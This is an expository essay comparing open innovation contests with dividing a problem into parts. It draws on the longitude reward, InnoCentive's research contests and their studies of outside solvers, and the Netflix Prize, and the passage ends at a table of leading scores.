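# Open innovation contests compared with dividing a problem into parts

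## Two ways to put a hard problem to many people

In an open innovation contest, an organisation publishes a problem it has not managed to solve and pays for the best answer anyone sends in. Companies and governments have run such contests for chemistry problems, prediction software and robot parts. A more familiar way to get many people to work on a hard problem is to divide it into parts, hand them out and combine the results. The two methods require different things of the people who do the work, and very different things of whoever commissions it.

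The seeker is the person or organisation that has the problem and pays for a solution. A solver is any person or AI model that attempts the problem. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses the term broadcast search for disclosing a problem to anyone and letting solvers decide for themselves whether they are qualified, instead of having a firm choose a supplier or consultant in advance. A contest is a broadcast problem with a prize, a deadline and a stated way of choosing the winner. The seeker normally collects many independent attempts at the whole problem and uses only the best one (best-of-many). The alternative is decomposition, in which someone splits the problem into subproblems, solvers work on these separately, and someone combines the results.

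Both methods need an evaluator, which is the person, panel, test or program that decides which attempt is best or good enough. Both also have an overseer, who is responsible for the result and must decide whether to rely on it. One person can do both jobs, but a program that ranks entries is only an evaluator, so someone else must be responsible for what happens when the winning entry is used.

Eighteenth-century Britain tried both ways of solving one problem, how to find a ship's longitude (its east-west position) at sea. A navigator can find latitude fairly easily from the height of the Sun or a star above the horizon. For longitude, the navigator must also know the time at a distant reference point, as *Book spotlight* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, explains. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, which is 15 degrees an hour, or one degree every four minutes. If it is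 noon on board and three in the afternoon in London, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. To give longitude to within half a degree at the end of a six-week voyage, a clock can drift by no more than two minutes in total, or about three seconds a day.

### Longitude as a contest

In July 1714 Parliament passed an act offering a public reward for a method of finding longitude at sea. William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, who had a scheme of their own, had lobbied for it, and according to *The Board of Longitude* (2025) their self-interested campaign led to rewards open to anyone. Under the terms set out in *Finding latitude in longitude* (Baker, 2014), a method accurate to one degree would earn £10,000, two-thirds of a degree £15,000, and half a degree £20,000. The Act named 24 commissioners as judges. They could release half of a reward once they agreed that the method made ships safer within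 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. They could also spend up to £2,000 on trials and give smaller sums for methods that fell short but were still useful.

Jeppesen and Lakhani illustrate broadcast search with the popular version of the episode. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, had declared that only an astronomical solution was possible. Many proposals arrived from people of every background. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, then found the practical solution by building a clock. In this version, an open invitation reached someone no panel of experts would have thought to ask.

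Historians have corrected much of this. Newton's evidence to Parliament in June 1714 was more guarded than the legend suggests. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude* records that his list of possible methods began with "a watch to keep time exactly", ahead of Jupiter's satellites and the Moon. His doubts were about the engineering. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* quotes him as saying that no one had yet made such a watch, because of the ship's motion, changes of heat and damp, and differences in gravity between latitudes. Newton also never sat in judgement on Harrison, as he died in 1727, before the commissioners held their first official meeting (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2014). A note of January 1742 on the copy of his opinion lists twelve men, including the astronomer James Bradley, who agreed that the watch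 would be the best method.

Harrison was still an outsider in one important respect, since he seems to have had no formal apprenticeship. A Royal Museums Greenwich article on the modern search for a new Harrison connects this with his unorthodox mechanics, which included large arcs of swing, his own way of compensating for temperature, and a sophisticated use of woods. His way of building a timekeeper was new, although the principle of using one to find longitude was old.

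The longitude scheme had no standing board of judges for its first decades, contrary to the popular story. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that Parliament never intended a board with regular meetings and only named people fit to judge ideas. Eight commissioners met for the first time in June 1737, to consider Harrison's first sea clock. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (2025), by the same historians, dates the Board's real start to the early 1760s, when it began to meet regularly and appointed a secretary, largely in response to arguments over sea trials. The phrase "Longitude Prize" is also mostly modern. A search of more than 180,000 digitised eighteenth-century publications found two uses of it (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2012). Parliament also set no closing date, so the scheme lacked one of the usual features of a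 contest.

The simplified story misleads most about money, because Harrison received grants during the decades he spent on the problem. When he came to London for support, Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and a commissioner, received him warmly but felt unable to judge his work, and sent him to the clockmaker George Graham, who became his ally. The commissioners granted Harrison £500 in 1737, half of it in advance, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* By 1760 his grants had reached £4,000, at a time when the Astronomer Royal's salary was £100 a year, according to Oxford University Press's *The historian and the longitude* (2017). For some 25 years, the scheme worked for Harrison much more like a research grant than a contest.

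It became something like a contest with Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4. The commissioners judged a first trial, on a voyage to Jamaica, insufficient. After a second, to Barbados in 1764, they accepted that the watch had kept time within the Act's strictest limit, but they did not pay in full. The Act required a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but set a single voyage as the test, and the Board, as Oxford University Press recounts, doubted that one voyage could establish so much. The result might have been luck, or it might have depended on one exceptional craftsman whose watch moderately competent makers could not reproduce at a reasonable cost. The Board therefore recommended paying £10,000 once Harrison had explained the watch, and the rest once other makers had shown they could produce similar ones. Parliament made this law in May 1765.

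Harrison explained the watch and received the £10,000. He and his son William thought that the full reward was already due and that the commissioners had changed the rules. They had a case about the test, since H4 had passed the one Parliament specified. In 1773, after years of lobbying, Parliament granted him a further £8,750, which was £1,250 less than the family claimed. Including earlier grants, he received more than £22,000, which was above the top reward in the Act.

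The Board's worry was also reasonable. H4 performed poorly in ten months of testing at Greenwich from 1766, although Harrison disputed the results. According to MacTutor, a copy by another watchmaker, Kendall, came well within the Act's limits, so at least one other person could build the watch. But Harrison's design never went into regular production. Ships eventually carried a quite different chronometer, which two later English makers, John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw, put into a manageable form.

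### Longitude as divided work

The Moon moves against the background of stars, so a navigator who can measure its distance from a star, and who has a table of predicted distances, can use the sky as a clock. Such tables were hard to make because the Moon moves irregularly. Newton failed to predict its motion in three editions of his *Principia*. Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer and map-maker, produced successful tables in the 1750s, and his widow later received £3,000 from the Board. Nevil Maskelyne, a future Astronomer Royal, tried the tables on a voyage to St Helena in 1761. His result was off by one and a half degrees, compared with errors of up to ten degrees from dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and heading), according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?*

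With this method, a sailor needed about four hours to calculate each result. To shorten this, Maskelyne had most of the arithmetic done on land, years ahead, and printed in an annual *Nautical Almanac*. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, two people employed as "computers" prepared the tables for the first six months of a year, two more prepared the second six months, and a "comparer" checked their work and corrected mistakes. The printed tables cut the sailor's calculation to about 30 minutes. A small network of these computers kept the almanac going from 1765 to 1809 (Croarken, 2003, *Tabulating the heavens*).

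None of the computers had to know how to find a ship's longitude. The Moon's position in March does not depend on the arithmetic for September, so the work could be split between the two halves of the year with almost no difficulty, and the comparer could find a computer's mistake without repeating any discovery. But without Mayer's tables, Maskelyne would have had no such calculations to divide among the computers.

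Online labour platforms revived this kind of arrangement in the 2000s as microtask crowdsourcing. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, a customer could cut a job into tasks of a few seconds or minutes, such as labelling one photograph, and pay strangers a few cents for each. Researchers later linked such tasks into longer crowd workflows. In the same years, contest companies published whole problems instead. InnoCentive, for example, put companies' research questions to outside scientists and offered a large sum for an answer to each.

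### What the seeker has to know in advance

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, provided the standard vocabulary for saying which problems someone can divide. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
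2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the permitted moves from one state to another.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge that may turn out to be relevant.
5. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation predicts the effects of actions accurately.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

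An ill-structured problem fails to meet some of these criteria. Simon insists that the boundary is vague, and that most problems start out ill structured and gain structure as people prepare them to be solved. His main example is an architect designing a house. At first the architect has no definite test of a good design, and nobody could list all the shapes and materials to consider. As the work goes on, the problem breaks up into smaller ones that are quite well structured. For instance, someone can design the heating once they know what indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and how fast the walls lose heat.

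Simon warns that a designer who works this way may neglect the relations between the subproblems, so that a later decision undoes an earlier solution without anyone noticing. His remedy is to divide the task into components that are as self-contained as possible. Elsewhere he called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more weakly with each other than the elements within each part do. Such a system can be shown as a square table with every element listed along both edges and, in each cell, a number for how strongly one element affects another. The large numbers sit in blocks along the diagonal. The numbers outside the blocks are small but not zero, so separate teams can work alone for a while, but somebody eventually has to reconcile their results. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship with about fourteen departments. Towards the end, the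 departments generally found that their requirements overlapped, and they met to settle the compromises.

Someone who divides a problem must therefore know how to choose parts that have few strong interactions with one another, and what information must pass between them. Maskelyne knew this about his problem. A commissioner who tried to divide up the design of an accurate sea watch in 1714 would not have known either thing, because the balance, the spring and the temperature compensation all affect one another, and no one yet had a working design that showed how.

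The organiser of a contest doesn't need to know any of that, but must be able to state the problem so that strangers understand it and recognise a solution when one arrives. Jeppesen and Lakhani call a clear problem statement and a solution criterion the indispensable condition for using a market to solve problems. They see broadcast search as suited to cases where the criterion is clear and the best approach is very uncertain. A contest relies heavily on the first item of Simon's list and leaves most of the rest to the solvers. Parliament could offer its reward without choosing between clocks and the Moon. Contests can still involve decomposition, since separating a question that outsiders can answer from a larger project may require dividing the project well. The criterion can also be hard to write, as the quarrel over "Practicable and Useful" showed.

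### Tasks beyond a single overseer

A task can be too much for the person in charge in several ways, and the longitude story has an example of each. The simplest is that the overseer may be unable to solve the problem, just as no commissioner could have built H4.

An overseer may also be unable to follow how someone else solved a problem. At the time of the Barbados trial, the Board had no detailed account of how the watch worked. It could still measure the result, because astronomers determined the island's longitude independently by observing Jupiter's satellites. The Board could check the watch's performance on a single voyage without understanding the method, but it needed that understanding when it asked whether other makers could make such a watch.

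Finally, the overseer may be unable to judge whether the answer is good. When Harrison first showed Halley his plans, Halley could not judge them and sensibly referred him to Graham, but this meant relying on Graham's judgement. The Board had a less obvious form of the problem in 1765. Everyone accepted the measurement, but the Board could not tell from one voyage whether the method was dependable or the watch had done well by chance. It also had to rely on evaluators with stakes of their own. Maskelyne, the astronomer in charge at Barbados, advocated the rival lunar method, and William Harrison complained that he was not impartial.

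Contests clearly help an overseer who cannot solve the problem, since the seeker is paying for a solution. Whether they help one who cannot follow or judge the solution is much less clear. A winner need not explain anything unless the rules require it, and the choice of winner is only as good as the evaluator. Decomposition looks more promising here, because a person can often check a small step when the whole is too large to take in. But Simon's warning about neglected interactions applies to checking as much as to design. Every part of a battleship can satisfy the department responsible for it, and the parts may still not fit together. Evidence from actual contests and experiments is needed to show how far either method helps an overseer follow and judge solutions.

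## InnoCentive: company research problems sent to outside scientists

Alph Bingham and Aaron Schacht had the idea for InnoCentive in 1998 at the American drug company Eli Lilly, according to InnoCentive (2016), and the service opened in 2001. Companies used it to publish research problems, most of which their own laboratories had failed to solve. Researchers later studied 166 of its early problems to learn how often an open call worked and whether the winners came from distant fields.

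### From problem statement to prize

Each contest began with a problem statement of two or three pages, which scientists at the company seeking a solution wrote with InnoCentive's staff. As Jeppesen and Lakhani describe, it set out the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline, the prize and the relevant scientific disciplines, in terms that people outside the field could follow. InnoCentive then emailed its registered solvers. Anyone with internet access could register, and InnoCentive did no screening.

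Solvers at first saw only an abstract. To read the full statement, they had to accept an agreement covering confidentiality, the reward and the rights to any invention. (Today, Wazoku's *Challenge Agreement* similarly becomes binding when solvers click to enter a contest's project room.) InnoCentive's solvers then worked without knowing who else was trying or how many solutions had come in. InnoCentive screened the submissions and passed on those that met the requirements. Scientists at the seeker's laboratory, who did not know the solvers' names, decided whether any submission met the criteria. The seeker company could award one prize, several or none. It was both evaluator and overseer, because it chose any winners and bore the consequences of its choice.

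Anyone who shows an invention to a possible buyer risks the buyer using it without paying. InnoCentive dealt with this risk by contract. Solvers gave the seeker only a temporary licence to evaluate their work. Before a winner received the prize and transferred the rights, InnoCentive asked the winner's employer to give up any claim. A seeker that rejected a solution gave up any right to use what it had read, and InnoCentive could audit the seeker's laboratories to enforce this. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier working paper on the same contests, mentions two cases in which an employer refused to release the rights.

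Some problems needed only a "paper", or theoretical, solution, which is a written proposal with detailed descriptions, specifications and supporting precedents, according to Innocentive's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One seeker, for example, wanted a formula for a simple, stable and safe injectable placebo. Other problems required "reduction to practice", meaning the solver also had to supply physical evidence that the solution worked, such as a chemical sample or experimental results. One such problem was to stabilise an enzyme at high pH. Companies asked for reduction to practice in 58% of the 166 problems.

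This difference affects how much the seeker must understand. A laboratory can test a sample without knowing how the solver made it, much as the Board of Longitude could time Harrison's watch. It has to judge a paper solution by its argument, and may find out whether the idea works only after paying for it.

### What happened to the 166 problems

The problems came from 26 companies in ten countries and appeared between June 2001 and January 2005. By the end of that period, InnoCentive had more than 80,000 registered solvers. On average, about 240 people read each full problem statement and 10 submitted a solution. Prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000, with a mean of $29,689. The companies declared 49 problems (29.5%) solved and gave 75 awards to 59 solvers.

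Results varied a lot between fields. Lakhani and colleagues report that outside scientists solved 22 of 71 problems in chemical synthesis and five of seven in biology, but only one of 16 in analytical chemistry and none of 11 in biochemistry.

In a survey of people who had submitted solutions, 72.5% of the winners said that they had built partly or wholly on existing solutions. Lakhani and colleagues report that 55% of winners had drawn on their own earlier work and 60% on other people's, with some doing both, and that 55% had made major changes to the work they used. Non-winners gave similar answers. This suggests that the contests often worked by finding someone who already had a good part of the solution but hadn't known about the problem.

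It is hard to say whether 29.5% is a good result. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no basis for comparing it with ordinary work in company or university laboratories. It looks impressive given that most of the companies had already failed to solve these problems, in some cases after several years. But the companies also chose which problems to publish, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that they may have picked ones that seemed solvable from outside or that mattered less to their strategy. Neither paper includes a fair test, which would mean taking problems on which laboratories were stuck, publishing a random half, and giving the laboratories more time and money for the rest.

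The contests were also cheap for seekers partly because the losers were not paid. Winners reported spending about 112 hours on their solutions and non-winners about 33. (The working paper gives 74 and 36 hours, but it used a somewhat different set of replies, and the later article is the better source.) If these averages hold for all roughly 1,640 submissions, solvers spent about 60,000 hours in total, and 49 problems were solved. A company that hired researchers to make the same number of attempts would have had to pay for all that time.

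Burke (2011), in *How An Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research*, quotes Edward Jung, the founder of Intellectual Ventures, as saying that a project should be divided before a contest. Someone who wants to invent the Boeing 787 should split the job into manageable pieces, such as finding a more efficient way to modulate turbine blades, rather than ask the public for an aeroplane. Jeppesen and Lakhani think some problems may have gone unsolved because the company that posed them had separated a question from its surroundings without noticing how strongly the two interacted. In a few cases, solvers working independently sent in different parts of an answer, and the company paid for the parts and then combined them.

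### Why an outsider might succeed

In the best-known InnoCentive case, a company's research laboratory observed a pathology during a drug discovery programme and could not explain it. The laboratory consulted leading toxicologists inside and outside the company, without success. It then published the problem, and within weeks a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of protein structure using crystals, had solved it. She used methods common in her own field and would not normally have come across a toxicology problem.

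Another contest, for a food-grade polymer delivery system, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist. Each used an approach that was familiar in their own field but new to the company that posted the problem.

Jeppesen and Lakhani explain such cases by distinguishing a solver's perspective, which is how the solver represents a problem, from the solver's heuristics, the rules used to search for an answer. They borrow an example from the social scientist Scott Page. A circle centred on the origin is easy to describe in polar coordinates, which use a distance and an angle, but a rectangle is awkward to describe that way and easy in ordinary Cartesian coordinates. Similarly, a problem that is very hard in one field's terms may be routine in another's.

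Page and the economist Lu Hong had made a more formal argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is the best. Each solver follows a fixed search rule from any starting solution and stops at one that is at least as good. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions where it stops, taken over all starting points. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another continues from the same solution, and the group stops when no member can improve on it.

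Hong and Page assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and that someone in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. They prove that if the pool of solvers is large enough, a group picked from it at random will outperform an equally large group of its best individuals. This is because a very large pool contains so many copies of the single best solver that they fill the entire group of top performers, and they all get stuck in the same places. A large random group contains every type of solver, so someone can always make the next improvement.

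The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this argument in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In her view, the theorem follows almost at once from its assumptions and supports no conclusion about real groups. The random group wins because it includes everyone, including the best solver, while the other group amounts to one person repeated. She also objected to equating the quantities in such a model with human attributes. Hong and Page's case does not rest on the theorem alone, because they also ran simulations in which a random group did slightly better than a group of the best solvers. But the simulated solvers searched a ring of random numbers, a task very different from laboratory chemistry.

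The model fits InnoCentive poorly because its solvers never saw one another's work and could not continue from where someone else got stuck. A simpler argument suits contests better. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all use the same method, and so succeed or fail together, the probability is still 5%. People from different fields are presumably less likely to fail for the same reason.

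This is a good argument for inviting people from many fields, as long as each has some real chance. Jeppesen and Lakhani stress that a solver has to be relevant as well as different. But it does not follow that any particular outsider is more likely to win than any particular insider. That stronger claim needs evidence about individuals.

### Testing the claim about distant specialists

Expertise distance is how far a problem lies from the solver's field. Jeppesen and Lakhani measured it by asking solvers to rate the problem they had worked on from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 at the boundary. They surveyed all 993 people who had submitted solutions, and 320 of them, including 39 winners, gave complete answers.

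The people who submit solutions are not a random sample of those who read the problems. Outsiders might enter only when they have an unusually good idea, for instance, and would then win more often simply because the weaker outsiders had stayed away. Jeppesen and Lakhani tried to deal with such effects by using a statistical model with two stages:

1. The first stage covers 12,786 people who had opened a problem statement. It estimates how likely each was to submit a solution, given the size of the prize, whether the problem required reduction to practice, whether it matched their stated interests, how many problems they had opened before, and their gender and ethnicity as inferred from their names.
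2. The second stage covers the 320 survey respondents. It estimates how likely each was to win, given their expertise distance, gender, familiarity with similar problems, scientific interests and hours of work. It also includes a correction, calculated from the first stage, for unmeasured factors that affect both entering and winning.

In this model, each step up the distance scale raised the chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points, a fairly large effect given that about 12% of the respondents had won. The statistical support is modest, however. The model's coefficient for distance is significant at the 5% level, but the 3.3-point effect calculated from it is significant only at the 10% level. For solvers who had worked in teams, the survey also did not cover their teammates' expertise. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out these 36 respondents, the coefficient shrank a little and its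 p-value rose to 0.11, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

Before any adjustment, winners rated the problem as only slightly farther from their own field than non-winners did. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical solver was working inside their field or near its edge. The correlation between distance and winning was only 0.088. Together with the other published averages, this implies that winners rated their distance at about 3.3 on average, not quite at the boundary of their field, and non-winners at about 2.8.

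The two-stage model also can't fully solve the problem it was meant for. Its first stage leaves out expertise distance, because nobody knows that distance for people who read a problem and did not enter. If outsiders enter only when they have a strong idea, the model can't directly correct for it. Jeppesen and Lakhani accept that their finding holds only for people who had already judged their own knowledge to be relevant. They expect that the benefit would become a disadvantage at greater distances, and that they saw only the rising part of the curve. The first stage also counts only 320 people as having submitted a solution, when 993 had done so, so it seems to predict who both submitted and answered the survey.

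Some of the uncertainty comes from who answered the survey. About two-thirds of all winners did, compared with fewer than a third of the others. This may have inflated the article's estimate for gender. Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that being a woman raised a solver's chance of winning by 23.4 percentage points, significant at the 1% level. They suggested that women, who are often kept at the margins of the scientific establishment, might bring fresh approaches, or that only very confident women entered. The gender of everyone who submitted is known, and in that full group 9 of the 113 women won (8.0%), as did 50 of the 880 men (5.7%), a gap that could easily be chance. Among survey respondents the gap was much wider, at 22% against 11%. The estimate for expertise distance could be inflated in the same way, but there is no full group to compare it with.

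Solvers also rated how far the problem was from their own field after the contest, when winners knew they had won. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that the companies posting the problems may have favoured unfamiliar approaches because the familiar ones had already failed in their own laboratories.

Retellings have often gone well beyond the finding. According to Burke, the typical winner's expertise lies "six disciplines removed" from the problem, but Jeppesen and Lakhani did not count disciplines. The phrase may come from their seven-point scale, whose ends are six steps apart, but the average winner was only about two steps from the end closest to the problem.

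Lakhani and colleagues also tested whether diversity helps by comparing problems instead of people. For each of 132 problems, they counted how many different scientific interests the submitters had listed when they registered. Problems with a count one standard deviation higher were 39% more likely to be solved, while the number of submissions made no clear difference of its own. Problems were also solved more often when each solver listed fewer interests, which suggests that a varied group of specialists is better than a group of generalists. This result fits the argument for inviting scientists from many fields, and it could hold even if outsiders are no better than insiders. However, it is only a correlation, and the measures overlap because each additional submission can add new interests to the count.

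### Later studies of distance

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, asked a later group of InnoCentive solvers the same question, on the same seven-point scale. They wrote to 3,005 people who had entered contests between December 2009 and May 2012, and analysed 230 solutions from contests in which the seeker had picked a winner. They found no clear effect of distance by itself. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of winning by 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29). The interval allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the result neither supports nor refutes the earlier one.

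Acar and van den Ende had expected the effect to depend on how people worked, so they asked solvers how many hours they had spent and whether they had drawn on one domain of knowledge or many. Among solvers who worked long hours, distance helped those who drew on few domains and hurt those who drew on many. It hardly mattered among people who put in little time. Insiders did best when they worked long hours and drew on many domains. Acar and van den Ende suggest that insiders need to look elsewhere to escape their field's habits, whereas outsiders already have an unusual starting point and need to concentrate on connecting it to the problem.

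The crystallographer fits this account well, since she applied the methods of one field she knew thoroughly. But the evidence for it is fairly thin. It depends on an interaction between three self-reported measures in about 220 cases (p = 0.008), and such interactions are often hard to reproduce. The study is also correlational, as Acar and van den Ende acknowledge. Hours of work had a clearer effect than distance, as in Jeppesen and Lakhani's data, although people may work longer because they can see that an idea is working.

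A third study, *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources* by Chan, Dow and Schunn, measured how far ideas, rather than people, were from the problem. It used data from OpenIDEO, a website where designers and members of the public propose solutions to social and environmental problems, such as what to do with discarded electronics. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as existing projects or observations from elsewhere. They then post proposed solutions, called "concepts", and cite the inspirations they used. A panel of experts shortlists the most promising concepts. The study analysed 707 concepts from 12 challenges, including 110 that the panels had shortlisted.

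They measured distance with a topic model, a program that uses patterns of words to estimate how much of each text is about each of several hundred topics. An inspiration was distant if its mix of topics had little in common with the challenge brief's. The program's scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of similarity (a correlation of 0.51). This method does not rely on solvers' opinions of themselves.

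Concepts inspired by nearer sources were more likely to be shortlisted. When the average distance of a concept's sources rose by one unit, which is about one standard deviation, its odds of making the shortlist fell by about a third, with a plausible range of a tenth to a half. This estimate accounts for how much feedback each concept received and whether it built on other shortlisted concepts. The pattern was much the same in all 12 challenges. Concepts that drew on the most distant sources did about as well as those that cited none.

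This need not contradict the InnoCentive stories, because an inspiration can be far from the problem but familiar to the solver. The winner of the toxicology problem was an expert in protein crystallography, a distant field. An OpenIDEO contributor who borrows an idea from an unfamiliar field must first learn enough about that field to see which parts carry over. Chan and colleagues suggest that expertise in the distant field may remove the need for this learning and filter out shallow analogies, though they knew of few or no studies that tested this directly. They also cite Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2013), whose work suggests that distance may improve the novelty of ideas more than their quality. The kind of problem may matter too, since a panel shortlisted the ideas for reviving cities, while a laboratory can test a proposed chemical.

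A seeker has good reason to show a problem to people from other fields, since they sometimes solve it and the seeker can't tell in advance which field the answer will come from. But the evidence doesn't justify preferring an outsider's entry to an insider's, or keeping insiders out. Judges can also be biased for or against unfamiliar ideas, which makes it harder to compare outsiders with insiders by who won.

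### InnoCentive under Wazoku

According to Innocentive's website, Wazoku, a company that sells innovation management software, acquired InnoCentive in 2020. In June 2025 the trade publication CMOtech reported that Wazoku was reviving the name for its marketplace, now spelled Innocentive. The contests have become more varied. Wazoku's *Activating Human Intelligence To Grow Value* advertises one, closing in November 2026, to create a "sonic identity" for the University of East London. The terms also vary. In Innocentive's *Innovation Builders*, a 2026 series run with the programming contest company Topcoder, entrants submit written proposals and winners grant only a non-exclusive licence, whereas winners of earlier Innocentive contests had to transfer their rights.

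CMOtech reports company figures of 700,000 members, more than 2,500 solved challenges, over $60 million in awards and an 80% success rate. That rate is far above the 29.5% of the early contests, but the two probably don't measure the same thing. In the early data, a problem counted as solved when the seeker paid for a solution, and the seeker was free to pay nobody. InnoCentive later added "ideation" challenges, which ask for ideas and guarantee at least one award, so they can hardly fail. In a Harvard contest around 2010, for example, entrants proposed research questions about type 1 diabetes, and 12 of about 150 submissions won $2,500 each, according to Burke. Solvers and seekers may also have improved, as Lakhani and colleagues found weak signs that companies did better with experience. Without a breakdown by type of challenge, the 80% figure can't show how often InnoCentive now solves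 problems that a company's own laboratory couldn't.

InnoCentive also continues to promote the idea that outsiders win. It claims on its website that 70% of its ideas come from fields and industries outside the problem area, and that in over 80% of successful solutions the winner did not match the seeker's hiring profile. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. The first covers ideas in general, so it could be true even if insiders won most of the prizes. The second is only loosely related to how far the winner's expertise is from the problem, because a retired chemist in another country might not fit a company's hiring profile but could still solve a problem in the middle of their own field.

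## The Netflix Prize: a contest won by combining entries

Netflix, an American company that rented out DVDs by post, could use a computer to score its contest entries, whereas scientists at InnoCentive's seeker companies had to read and judge submissions. In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. A team of seven people won in 2009 by combining hundreds of sets of predictions. By then, many of the leading competitors had teamed up with rivals.

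### Predicting film ratings

Netflix's customers rated films from one to five stars, and its Cinematch software used the ratings to recommend other films. Bell, Bennett and colleagues recount in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (2009) that researchers had published many other prediction methods but tried them on only a few million ratings, whereas Netflix had about a billion. Netflix's small team would have needed a long time to test them all on that many ratings, so Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest instead.

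Netflix scored predictions by their root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 3 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 5, 3 and 1, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 stars. Their squares are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67, so the RMSE is about 1.29. This is higher than the average error of 1 star because squaring gives extra weight to the largest error.

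Netflix released about 100 million ratings, which 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. It had set aside each customer's most recent ratings, up to nine of them, and split these at random into three sets of about 1.4 million, as Koren (2009) explains in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*:

- The probe set came with the actual ratings, so teams could test their programs on it as often as they liked.
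- For the quiz set, Netflix kept the ratings secret but showed each team's score on a public leaderboard.
- For the test set, Netflix kept both the ratings and the scores secret, and used the scores to decide the prize.

The quiz and test sets were both hidden test sets, meaning data withheld from solvers and used to score their entries. Teams submitted predictions for both sets together, at most once a day, without knowing which ratings belonged to which set. If the leaderboard had decided the prize, teams could have tuned their programs to the quirks of the quiz set, a problem that later became familiar in Kaggle's contests.

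Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514 on the quiz set, almost 10% better than the 1.0540 from predicting each film's average rating. Netflix wanted a further improvement of about the same size. The target was 0.8563 on the quiz set and 0.8572 on the slightly harder test set (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*). Koren thinks Netflix was lucky to choose 10%, since a slightly different figure would have made the contest too easy or impossibly hard.

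The rules, as copied on Jsoftware's website (2006), kept the contest open until at least October 2011. They also offered a yearly Progress Prize of $50,000 for improving by at least 1% on the previous year's best entry. To collect it, winners had to publish their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, winners kept their rights and only had to give Netflix a non-exclusive licence.

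### From early gains to merged teams

Thousands of teams signed up within days, and within months a few had beaten Cinematch by several percent. One big advance came from Brandyn Webb, who competed under the name Simon Funk. Sill recounts in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010) that Funk suddenly appeared in fourth place and then described his method in detail on his website.

The method was matrix factorisation, which is easiest to explain starting from a prediction that leaves out personal taste. In Koren's example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more, and a customer called Joe tends to give 0.3 less than other people. The basic prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

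Matrix factorisation adjusts the predicted rating for how well the film suits the customer. The program gives every film a list of numbers, and every customer a list of the same length. It multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. If *Titanic* has the numbers 1.0 and −0.5, and Joe has 0.4 and 0.2, the adjustment is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the prediction rises from 3.9 to 4.2 stars.

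The program adjusts the numbers repeatedly until its predictions fit the known ratings well. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for, but some turn out to have an obvious meaning. Sill describes one that was high for teen comedies and low for classics such as *Citizen Kane*.

Because Funk had published the method, anyone could use it, and it became the leading technique in the contest. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) credits the contest with showing that the method was better than the older nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a customer's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films.

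The same three researchers made up BellKor, which started at AT&T Labs and led for most of the first summer. They found that the two kinds of method had complementary weaknesses. Nearest-neighbour methods worked best with 50 or fewer similar films and so ignored much of what a customer had rated, while matrix factorisation was bad at spotting strong links among a few films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* series. BellKor's entry for the first Progress Prize combined 107 sets of predictions made with many versions of both methods.

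Just before the deadline in October 2007, four of BellKor's rivals merged into two teams. One of these, formed by Hungarian researchers and Princeton undergraduates, matched BellKor's score with an entry submitted 72 seconds before BellKor's, so it would have won a tie. BellKor turned down several offers to merge, improved its last entry slightly, and won by 8.43% to 8.38%.

Progress then became much slower. The table gives the main scores on the quiz set, mostly from the winners' own papers.

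| Date | Leading entry | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| October 2007 | BellKor | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| Late 2008 | BellKor and BigChaos | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
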